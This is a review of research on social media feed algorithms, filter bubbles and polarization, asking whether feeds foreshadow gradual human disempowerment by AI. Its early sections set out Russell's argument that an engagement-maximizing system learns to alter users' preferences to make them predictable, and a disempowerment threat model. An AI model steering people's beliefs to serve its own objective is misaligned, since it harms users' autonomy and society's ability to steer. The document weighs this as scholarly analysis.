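# Filter bubbles, polarization and the claim that social media feeds foreshadow human disempowerment

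## The claim that feed algorithms are an early sign of disempowerment

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok carry far more posts than anyone could read, so they use software called a feed algorithm to choose which posts each user sees and in what order. It works largely by predicting what the user will react to. For about fifteen years, critics have blamed feed algorithms for surrounding people with views like their own and setting them against each other. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) go further and see the feed as an early case of *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in those areas, without a sudden takeover.

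The precursor claim is that today's feed algorithms are an early instance of humans gradually losing influence to AI systems. It matters because almost everything else in the larger argument is about the future. Researchers can't experiment on an economy that has no workers, but they can record what people see on Facebook, randomly reorder their feeds, and pay them to stay off the site for a month.

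### How a feed ranks posts

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Twitter's (now X's) feed was almost entirely chronological until 2016, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

Facebook orders its feed in several steps, according to Meta's own description, *Facebook Feed AI system*. The software first gathers what a user's friends, pages and groups have posted, and a lightweight model cuts this to about 500 posts. Further models use records of past behaviour, such as how often the user scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the past week, to estimate whether the user would scroll past each post, open it, or follow its link out of Facebook and stay there a while. The system combines these estimates into a final score and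 puts the highest-scoring post at the top. X works in a similar way. Its ranked "For You" feed is the default, and users have to switch to "Following" themselves, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* explains. The code that X released in January 2026 ranks posts by predicted engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, though the release appears to lack the weights that would show why one post ranks above another.

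Engagement means measured reactions, such as clicks, likes, replies, reshares and time spent. Platforms also care about other things, above all revenue, but Narayanan points out that no company can trace how showing a user one post affects whether that user still uses the platform a year later. Companies can immediately see whether the user clicked, so they use engagement as a proxy for their other goals.

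The formula that Facebook introduced in 2018 shows how much hangs on the details. Leaving aside an adjustment for how close the user is to the poster, it was a weighted sum of probabilities:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(comment) × P(comment) + w(reshare) × P(reshare) + …

A machine-learning model estimated the probability of each reaction, and employees set the weights by hand. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. Suppose a holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reshare, while an angry political post has a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reshare. The photo scores 0.23 and the political post 0.35, so the political post ranks higher. Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020, after finding that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. With the new weight, the photo scores about 0.20 and the political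 post about 0.07, so the photo ranks higher.

Chronological order has biases too, such as favouring whoever posts most often. Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, points out in Computing's *Social media* that newest-first is also an algorithm. An experiment that swaps one feed for the other therefore compares two ways of ranking, and can't measure the effect of having an algorithm rather than none.

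### Russell's argument about predictable users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known argument that feeds do more than serve existing tastes.

1. A platform sets its algorithm to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears.
2. Showing people what they already like is one way to raise that probability. Changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict is another, and Russell thinks it is the real solution to the problem the platform has set.
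3. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click.
4. An algorithm that learns from clicks will therefore come to push users towards the extremes. The user's mind is part of the environment that it can alter to increase its own reward.

Russell lists the resurgence of fascism, and perhaps the end of the European Union and NATO, among the consequences. He then asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do, extending his argument from social media to AI in general. He returned to this argument in his BBC Reith Lectures. Computing reported him saying there that today's feed algorithms are not very intelligent and don't know that humans exist, and that more sophisticated ones could manipulate people far more effectively.

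Whether a feed algorithm would learn to change users' politics depends largely on how far into the future its training counts clicks. Suppose a moderate clicks on 4 in 100 political posts, and a committed partisan clicks on 12 in 100 from their own side. Turning the moderate into a partisan would triple the clicks, but it might take months, and the posts that did it might get fewer clicks in the meantime than a recipe or a football result. Only a system that credits today's post with next month's clicks would learn to show them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) accordingly attributes the direct incentive to manipulate users to long-horizon training, though its experiments use simulations, not a live platform. A feed that scores each post by the chance of a reaction to that same post doesn't count later clicks, at least in the ranking step.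 Companies do consider longer-term effects themselves when they test a new version on some users and track how many keep opening the app, in a few cases for about a year.

There is also some reason to doubt that users have become very predictable. On most platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the algorithm recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. Narayanan attributes this to people being "just not that predictable" rather than to bad engineering. He adds that the algorithms are good at predicting what will appeal to a crowd or a niche, and that their power and danger lie mostly in this aggregate accuracy. They could therefore still cause harm, but in a different way from the one Russell describes.

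### Changing preferences or serving them

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (April 2021), Zach Freitas-Groff asked for the missing data. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could and would do what Russell describes, but he was surprised by the claim that it was already happening. He reasoned that changing people is hard, so any gain an algorithm got from making someone more predictable would be swamped by random noise and by the much larger gain from showing that person something they already wanted to click.

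He also distinguished changing someone's preferences from giving them new information. If YouTube introduces someone to an unfamiliar channel and they go on to watch thirty of its videos, their behaviour has changed and the platform has profited, but they may have found something they would always have liked. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he also posted the question, one commenter doubted this distinction and asked whether a view about abortion would count as a preference or as information. The same commenter thought algorithms could change people without any novel mechanism, because they steer people to media and media change people.

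Another participant proposed testing Russell's mechanism by asking whether training would still produce an algorithm that served extreme content if that content did not make users more predictable. The participant guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks immediately. If so, a feed could radicalize people as a side effect, and step 2 of Russell's argument would not be needed to explain it. The harm to users might be the same, but the two cases have very different implications for forecasts about AI, since a side effect need not grow with the system's skill at manipulation.

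Ordinary platform data won't settle this question. When a system keeps retraining on behaviour it helped produce, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about its users, whether they have changed on their own, or whether it has led them to behave in ways that suit its objective. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes this difficulty, which is the main reason to look to randomized experiments.

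### From feeds to disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the disempowerment argument, and feeds play only a small part in it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without them. States need taxpayers and soldiers, firms need workers and customers, and ideas need people to hold and spread them. Once AI can do the work and the thinking, that dependence ends, and so does much of the pressure on institutions to give people what they want.

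"Gradual Disempowerment" discusses feeds mainly in its chapter on culture. Kulveit and colleagues write there that recommendation algorithms and routine A/B testing have already made content "increasingly addictive", and that AI could find and exploit psychological weaknesses even more efficiently. They compare future human artists catering to AI audiences with today's creators catering to the quirks of recommendation algorithms. Yet they also write that technologies before AI "always remained tools" through which humans took part in culture, and that humans were indispensable to its spread. A feed algorithm of the past decade fits that description fairly well, since people both wrote and read the posts.

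Feed algorithms are evidence for a secondary premise, that where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, software will optimize for those rewards more aggressively than people did. They are poor evidence for the main premise, which is about software replacing people. If feeds turned out not to be an early sign of disempowerment at all, the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues would lose an example, but its structure would stay the same.

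Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, a workshop paper that builds on theirs, makes the much bolder claim that social media algorithms have already shown that AI-mediated selection of culture can "radicalise political discourse, shift electoral outcomes, and erode institutional trust" across whole societies, within a decade and with relatively primitive systems. Sahoo supports this sentence with a single citation to a work from 2014, two years before Twitter had a ranked feed. Elsewhere, Sahoo places recommendation algorithms with the printing press, among technologies that shaped human participation in culture without replacing it.

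Sahoo argues that culture forms the standards by which people judge culture, so people whose values had drifted under the influence of AI might not feel any loss or complain. Users' contentment would then be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Researchers could still test the claim by giving a random half of a group a different feed and comparing the two halves, even if nobody in either half had noticed a change.

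### Five links to test

For feeds to be an early case of disempowerment, five things have to be true:

1. The algorithm pursues a goal that users do not endorse.
2. It changes what they see.
3. What they see changes what they think or want.
4. The change persists.
5. People collectively lose the power to steer.

Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the next, and the public argument often jumps from the second to the fifth.

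On the goal, the claim is stronger if what people react to differs widely from what they say they value. It is weaker if the two match closely, or if people who have tried both ranked and chronological feeds consistently prefer the ranked one. There is decent evidence of a gap. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and then examined their feeds. The "For You" algorithm was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, apparently because people reply to what annoys them. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also distinguished between content that draws engagement and content that an ideal feed would put first. However, Thorburn notes that many people prefer engagement-based feeds to chronological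 ones in certain contexts.

What people see is the easiest step in the argument to measure. Researchers can compare an account's ranked and chronological feeds and calculate how much more often a kind of post appears in the ranked one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) does this for X, on a scale where 0% means equal rates and a positive figure means amplification. If the figures for political or hostile posts were near zero, the argument would fail at this step.

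The activist and writer Eli Pariser popularized the term *filter bubble* in his 2011 book of that name. It describes the narrowed view of the world that arises when an algorithm shows people what suits their existing interests and opinions. An *echo chamber* is a group whose members mostly hear one another, chiefly because of the contacts and sources they choose. A remedy for one might not help with the other, since switching off the ranking doesn't change who a person's friends are. To tell them apart, researchers measure how much of a feed comes from *like-minded sources* (friends, pages and groups that share the user's political leaning) and how much from *cross-cutting* ones, which lean the other way. The media scholar Axel Bruns doubts that filter bubbles exist in any strong form. The Stanford result also weighs against the idea, since a feed full of posts that offend the user's values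 is not limited to what suits their opinions.

Experiments can test whether any of this changes minds. Some alter the feed, as academics working with Meta did around the 2020 US election. In a *deactivation experiment*, researchers pay randomly chosen users to stop using a platform for some weeks. In both kinds, researchers then compare the groups, often on *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Someone who rates their own party at 75 degrees out of 100 and the other at 25 has a gap of 50. A reliable difference between the groups supports the claim, although Freitas-Groff asked about changes in what people want, which a change in opinion does not establish.

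Studies report such differences in *standard deviations* (s.d.), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Philine Widmer, a co-author of an experiment with US users of X in summer 2023, told PsyPost in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that the effects on political opinions after seven weeks ran from about 0.08 to 0.12 s.d., which is small by the usual conventions. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 s.d. moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. An effect that is small for each person can still be large for a country. If a public were split exactly in half on a yes-or-no question and everyone moved by 0.12 s.d. in the same direction, the split would become roughly 55 to 45.

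A *null result* is a study's failure to detect an effect, and it rules out only effects large enough for the study to detect. If a trial cannot detect effects below 0.2 s.d., a null result does not rule out the shift in the example. A null result from a trial that can detect effects as small as 0.02 s.d. is strong evidence against the claim, at least for the platform and weeks studied.

Researchers can test whether a feed algorithm's influence persists by measuring opinions again after the treatment ends. If opinions drift back once the old feed returns, the influence lasts only as long as the exposure. In the X experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and that users kept following them after switching it off. This is one way a brief exposure can have lasting effects.

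People's collective power to steer is the hardest thing to test, and experiments on individuals are the wrong way to test it. Narayanan points out that a trial assumes that what happens to one user doesn't affect the others, but if feeds weaken a democracy, they weaken it for the control group too. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt also places much of the damage in institutions, where such trials can't measure it. The evidence would have to come from comparisons between countries or periods, or from what happens when people try to change a feed. Repeated failure by users, companies and legislatures to get the feeds they want would support the claim, while success would count against it.

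Facebook's record offers evidence for and against the claim. Its 2018 formula was meant to show more content from friends and family but ended up spreading outrage, which suggests that the engineers had little control. In 2021 the company built a model to demote posts that users had judged "bad for the world", but deployed a weaker version after seeing people open the app less often. In that case, managers seem to have chosen engagement rather than lost control of the algorithm. The same doubt applies to X, where, according to Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI, earlier versions of the code openly favoured posts by the owner, Elon Musk. An owner who skews a feed in his own favour takes influence away from everyone else, but the precursor claim requires influence to pass to the AI rather than to another person.

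## What people see in their feeds, and whether changing the mix changes minds

### The case against the filter bubble

Axel Bruns of Queensland University of Technology disputes the idea of filter bubbles in a book, *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019), and an article, *Filter bubble* (2019). He argues that the term is too vague to test, that most people come across a wide range of sources online, and that blaming algorithms distracts from the social causes of polarization.

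Pariser's founding example of a filter bubble was two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. One got news and the other got information for investors. Pariser never clearly defined "filter bubble", and Bruns complains that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein never clearly defined "echo chamber" either. Researchers therefore supply their own definitions, so one team can report a bubble where another finds none. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and noted that researchers still often use the two terms interchangeably, and that the literature has at least twelve definitions of polarization.

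Bruns minimally defines an echo chamber as a group of people who choose to connect mainly with each other, for instance by following or friending, and a filter bubble as a group who choose to communicate mainly with each other, for instance in comments. His definition of a filter bubble leaves out the algorithm, which was the point of Pariser's idea. Evidence that people talk across political lines can therefore refute a filter bubble in Bruns's sense without settling whether algorithmic ranking narrows what they see.

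Bruns's evidence is strongest on search engines. Three studies from 2018, in the United States and Germany, found that people with different interests and politics got largely overlapping results, which undercuts Eli Pariser's story of two friends who searched for "BP" and got very different results. For social media, Bruns cites an analysis for the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung before the 2017 German election. It found that followers of the main parties' Facebook pages, except those of the far-right AfD, shared many non-political interests and overlapped on pages about news, entertainment and sport. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. Bruns also points out that between 1996 and 2016 polarization in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the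 internet.

The survey and the long-run comparison are weaker evidence than the search studies, because people may misjudge their friends' politics and a comparison of heavy and light internet users can't isolate the effect of feeds. But if polarization grew fastest among people who were rarely online, feeds can hardly be its main cause.

Bruns calls the alarm about filter bubbles a moral panic. He suggests that it benefits journalists and established politicians, who can avoid examining their own failings by saying that technology has trapped the people who stopped listening to them. In his view, the filter that matters is "in our heads", because people see the same information and interpret it in opposing ways.

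Ignas Kalpokas, a self-described pessimist about social media, reviewed Bruns's *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* for LSE. He agreed that the bubble theory rests on few studies, but thought Bruns gave little support for his premise that people get varied media elsewhere, at a time when use of traditional media is falling. Even people with access to varied sources might ignore them, he argued, because they enjoy having their opinions confirmed. He also accused Bruns of attacking a straw man by arguing that bubbles could have political effects only if people chose their contacts purely on politics and posted about nothing else. Kalpokas replied that an algorithm can learn people's preferences and narrow the posts they see, whatever their reasons for choosing their friends.

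Bruns restated his position in *Hyperconnectivity, Not Isolation* (2026), arguing that the trouble comes from too much connection. Committed partisans need to know what their opponents think, if only to ridicule it. The far-right site Breitbart, for example, often links to the New York Times, framing the articles so that its readers will reject them. Conspiracy theories spread because the fringe is only a few clicks from the mainstream. Bruns also blames several platforms for spreading disinformation.

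He also writes that an information cocoon would have to be nearly absolute to detach people from reality, and that seeing slightly more agreeable content is unlikely to do it. The claim that feeds create near-absolute cocoons is easy to refute, but whether a tilted feed makes people somewhat more partisan still needs testing. Davis (2024), in *Finding a Connection Between Digital Communication, Echo Chambers and Polarization*, challenges what he sees as a new consensus that echo chambers contribute little. Testing the effect of a tilted feed properly requires a platform's own records and some control over its feed.

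### Who controlled the Meta studies

Meta worked with a group of academics on research around the 2020 US election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 more researchers, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The academics took no money from Meta. They preregistered their analyses, filing their plans before the data were available so that they could not pick whichever outcomes looked best afterwards. The lead academic authors had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

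Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credited the academics with "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for more than 500 hours as its rapporteur. In Hendrix's interview *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023), he stood by his verdict that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the academics had "independence by permission".

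Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data, so the academics checked code and watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. They could compare existing options, such as ranked and chronological feeds, but Meta did not let them invent new ones that might have shown how to build a better Facebook. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After a journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team had network data of a different kind.

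Meta's researchers also expected the feed experiments to show little, and they recommended finishing those papers first. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner said this could be read as an attempt to open with reassuring headlines. He also gave Hendrix an innocent explanation, that experiments are quicker to analyse.

Wagner's criticisms apply more to the choice of questions than to the results. A preregistered null result is no less reliable because Meta hoped for it. But Meta could exclude bolder tests, and the academics had to rely on its software to classify users as liberal or conservative.

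### How much of a feed comes from the user's own side

The basic facts about exposure come from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the project's first papers. Meta's software scored each adult user in the United States from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Each page or group was given the average score of its audience. Nyhan and colleagues classed sources at 0.4 or below as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither.

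In the summer of 2020, the median Facebook user got 50.4% of the posts in their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. Like-minded sources supplied more than three quarters of the posts for 20.6% of users and less than a quarter for 23.1%. Daily users had much the same mix. Politics made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%.

Bruns is right, then, that near-total isolation is unusual. But a fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States is more than 45 million people, and Facebook's records seem to conflict with the Pew survey. Just over half of users got most of their posts from their own side, while only 23% had told Pew that most of their network agreed with them. The records count posts, whereas the survey counted people, so friends who post a lot weigh more in the Facebook figures. Those figures also classify posts by who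 posted them, not by their content, so a cake recipe posted by a conservative counts as like-minded content for a conservative friend.

Most of this tilt seems to come from the friends, pages and groups people choose. Iyer reports that when the project gave some users a chronological feed, like-minded sources still supplied 48.1% of their posts, compared with 53.7% in the ranked feed. Ranking also slightly raised the share from cross-cutting sources. On these figures, the typical Facebook feed looks more like a mild echo chamber than a filter bubble.

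Political news is more divided. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, tracked links to political news among 208 million US users. They compared the people who could have seen each link, because a friend, page or group had posted it, with those who did see it and those who clicked or reacted. Segregation rose at each step. Measured by website, the segregation index for news people saw was about 0.35, which would result, for example, if the average conservative saw sites with a 65% conservative audience and the average liberal saw sites with a 30% conservative audience.

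Far more sites and stories had an almost wholly conservative audience than an almost wholly liberal one, and most of the misinformation circulated on the right. Pages and groups divided people more than friends did, probably because people choose pages and groups with politics in mind. These findings are compatible with the milder division in whole feeds, because posts with political news links made up only 3.9% of what users saw.

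González-Bailón and colleagues attributed the rising segregation partly to Facebook's algorithm. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a 2023 letter to *Science*, argued instead that ranking did not increase partisan segregation overall. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure segregation by website or by individual story. A newspaper with a mixed audience may publish one article that mostly liberals read and another that mostly conservatives read, so figures for whole sites understate the division. A longer critique, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, adds that in the chronological-feed trial, ranking reduced exposure to political content from like-minded sources.

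The segregation is real, whatever causes it, but the critics have the stronger argument. Whether people see a link they could have seen depends on many things besides ranking, including how often they log in and how far they scroll. A randomized comparison accounts for those other factors, and it does not show the algorithm sorting political content by party.

### Changing the mix

If like-minded posts make people more partisan, showing fewer of them should make people less partisan. Nyhan and colleagues tested this on 23,377 US users recruited through invitations at the top of the feed. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they ranked all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for a randomly chosen half of the users. They used the strongest setting that would not leave some feeds almost empty, and it changed the average mix of posts considerably.

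| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that lean neither way | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From sources that repeatedly post misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

On a typical day, people with the altered feed saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143. They spent about as long on Facebook as before and were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

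Participants did not measurably change on any of the eight outcomes surveyed after the election, which included affective polarization, ideological extremity, views of the candidates and belief in false claims about the election. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each outcome. They also looked for effects in subgroups, such as strong partisans and people who had seen the most like-minded content, and found none in 272 tests. They published an author correction to the paper in November 2023.

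A limit of 0.12 s.d. is about the size of the largest shift in opinion in the 2023 experiment on X, so by itself it would not rule out smaller effects of that kind. But seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero, and the trial could detect a change of 0.019 s.d. in affective polarization. The eighth, 0.056 s.d. for vote choice and views of the candidates, pointed towards more partisan answers among people who saw fewer like-minded posts.

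Nyhan and colleagues suggest that Facebook is only a small part of most people's information, and that persuasion is hard during a bitter election. The trial also took place while Meta was making emergency changes to its feeds. Most participants had presumably formed their views over years of using Facebook and watching television, and three months of a different mix may not reverse any effect of those years. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, so they could not tell whether increasing it would polarize people.

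In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested slanted recommendations in four experiments with a total of 8,883 people, using a copy of YouTube's interface filled with real YouTube videos. In the first three, participants watched an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to a total of five videos. The balanced version offered two videos on each side of the issue. The slanted version offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that did not. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates were randomly assigned one from either side.

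Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the liberal share of videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Attitudes barely moved, although the experiments could detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions were in the largest experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

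The fourth experiment tested the *rabbit hole*, the idea that recommendations lead people to ever more extreme material. Participants watched a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at one level, and the escalation made no detectable difference. The side the videos took did modestly affect moderates, so the null result does not simply mean that videos can't persuade. Liu and colleagues also found that YouTube's actual recommendations after an extreme video were slightly more moderate on average.

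The slanted feed was a weak version of Pariser's bubble. It differed from the balanced feed by one video in four and still offered the other side every time. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and the recommendations did not draw on anyone's viewing history. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of use, or on a small, susceptible group. Their experiments added like-minded content, which the Facebook trial did not do, but neither team tested what happens when a feed grows steadily more one-sided for years.

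### Posts that clash with users' values

Both experiments rested on the assumption that the danger lies in too much agreement, but X's algorithm seems to show people more disagreement. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports the Stanford study in which X's ranked feed boosted posts at odds with users' values. The researchers collected the feeds through a browser extension in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts that people chose to follow generally matched their values, so the ranking introduced the mismatch.

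Researchers who studied X's algorithm concluded that people who argued with a post in the replies would then get more posts like it. Users mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to object. Although replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the algorithm appeared to give replies much more weight than likes.

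The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, the team writes in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East). The researchers think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. But the algorithm also tended to amplify posts about tradition, rules and safety, and to demote posts about caring for others and protecting nature. That tilt would probably clash more with Democrats' values even if nobody replied to posts, so it may be a simpler explanation. The study was observational, so it can't separate the two explanations, and Epstein told 404 Media that the cause of the partisan gap needed more research.

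This counts against the filter bubble, at least on X, because the algorithm showed people posts that didn't suit them, while the posts that did came from their own choices. It fits Bruns's later view that people see too much of what they oppose, but it does not show that users got a fair sample of the other side. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's ranking amplified angry posts attacking the opposing group, and such posts can easily come from a user's own side.

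The same result is evidence of a conflict of goals, the first of the five links, because when someone replied angrily to a post, X's algorithm showed them more posts like it. The conflict is not complete, since some people enjoy an argument, and a survey of someone's deepest values doesn't show what they want to read day to day. Epstein and colleagues also did not measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

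Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, replied to the study in August 2026 that the model predicting replies had been the largest source of rage bait, and that X had known this. He said the company had recently cut rage bait by an order of magnitude by giving predicted replies 15 times the weight when the post came from a friend. If he is right, X was able to identify the problem and largely correct it by changing a weight. Users had no say in the weight before or after the change.

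## Experiments that changed the ranking algorithm

### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Nyhan and colleagues left Facebook's feed algorithm running and only moved like-minded posts further down. In the same project with Meta, another team, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), switched the algorithm off for some users. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization, both in feelings about the parties and in views on issues, and to leave users knowing less about the campaign.

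People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. Some of that time went to competitors, and Iyer reports increases of 36% for TikTok and 20% for YouTube. On both platforms, people also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half.

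Guess and colleagues detected no change in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or turnout. Some US lawmakers had called for chronological feeds as a remedy, and Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* noted that the results did not support this remedy. Fortune (2023) reported that David Lazer of Northeastern University, who worked on the project's first four papers, thinks Facebook users look for posts they agree with and the algorithms make this easier.

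Guess and colleagues thought three months might be too short to see an effect. The participants' friends also kept their ranked feeds, so the algorithm could influence what those friends posted and therefore what the chronological group read.

Iyer also describes a companion trial that removed reshares, which Facebook's 2018 formula had counted as 30 likes each. Users without reshares saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. They spent only about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group and showed some signs of knowing less about the news. The two groups did not detectably differ in polarization, trust in the media, belief that the election was legitimate or support for political violence.

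### Meta's emergency changes

The ranked feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison differed from Facebook's normal one. During the trial, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news links over the surrounding year. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual from election day on 3 November 2020 until early March 2021. Bagchi and colleagues worried that readers would wrongly credit Facebook's everyday algorithm with protecting people from misinformation.

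Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut that share by 24% throughout the trial, the share in an ordinary ranked feed would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological one. This estimate probably overcorrects, because the drop began almost halfway through the trial. But misinformation may have surged after the election, in which case the changes cut the share by more than 24%. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. The ranked feed probably still showed less misinformation than the chronological one, but by a smaller margin than the paper reported.

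The objection matters less for the other findings. It gives no reason to doubt that people used the platforms less without ranking. It might affect the null result on polarization, since Meta had already cleaned up the ranked feed and a chronological feed therefore had less harm to undo, but Bagchi and colleagues did not show that this hid an effect. The objection applies less to the trials on reshares and like-minded sources, because both groups in each trial kept Facebook's algorithm and presumably got the same emergency changes.

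Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues replied that this caveat did not cover a comparison feed that changed during the experiment. *Science* had published the trial, and in its editorial *Context matters in social media*, Thorp and Vinson (2024) wrote that the project showed how complicated such research is and that it needed more attention.

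Guess and colleagues had registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could therefore improve its algorithm while it knows it is being studied. The episode also suggests that Meta could reduce misinformation when it wanted to. Some employees say it later dropped the safeguards to increase growth, which again looks more like a management decision than a loss of control.

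### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta trial took the ranked feed away from people who were used to it. On X, researchers could test the effect of introducing a ranked feed, because some users had already chosen the chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological one.

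Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of views on policy and current news 0.12 s.d. to the right, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Among those who started on the ranked feed, switching it off made no detectable difference. The averages for some of the individual outcomes show the pattern:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
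|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed ended up roughly where its existing users were, and people who switched away from it didn't move much. A lasting effect of the algorithm would produce this pattern, but so might differences between the people who choose each feed. Those differences can't explain the gap between the first two columns, because people were randomly assigned to those groups.

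The null result for switching the algorithm off is fairly precise. The reported statistics imply that it rules out a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 s.d., so the trial would have detected a full reversal of the 0.12 s.d. rightward shift. Switching the algorithm on or off moved a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization by less than 0.01 s.d.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to which accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred participants. Posts from news organizations were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27% more common, conservative posts 20% and liberal posts 3%. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts.

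The researchers then checked what these people would see if they went back to a chronological feed. Posts from conservative accounts were 60% more common there than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, because the users now followed the accounts that wrote them. If long-standing users of the ranked feed chose which accounts to follow in the same way, switching the algorithm off would leave much of its influence in place.

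That is good evidence for the first half of the explanation, though the sample for this check was small. The second half is an inference from a different group, since nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed opinions only once after the switch, at the end of the seven weeks, so they could not see whether the shift faded.

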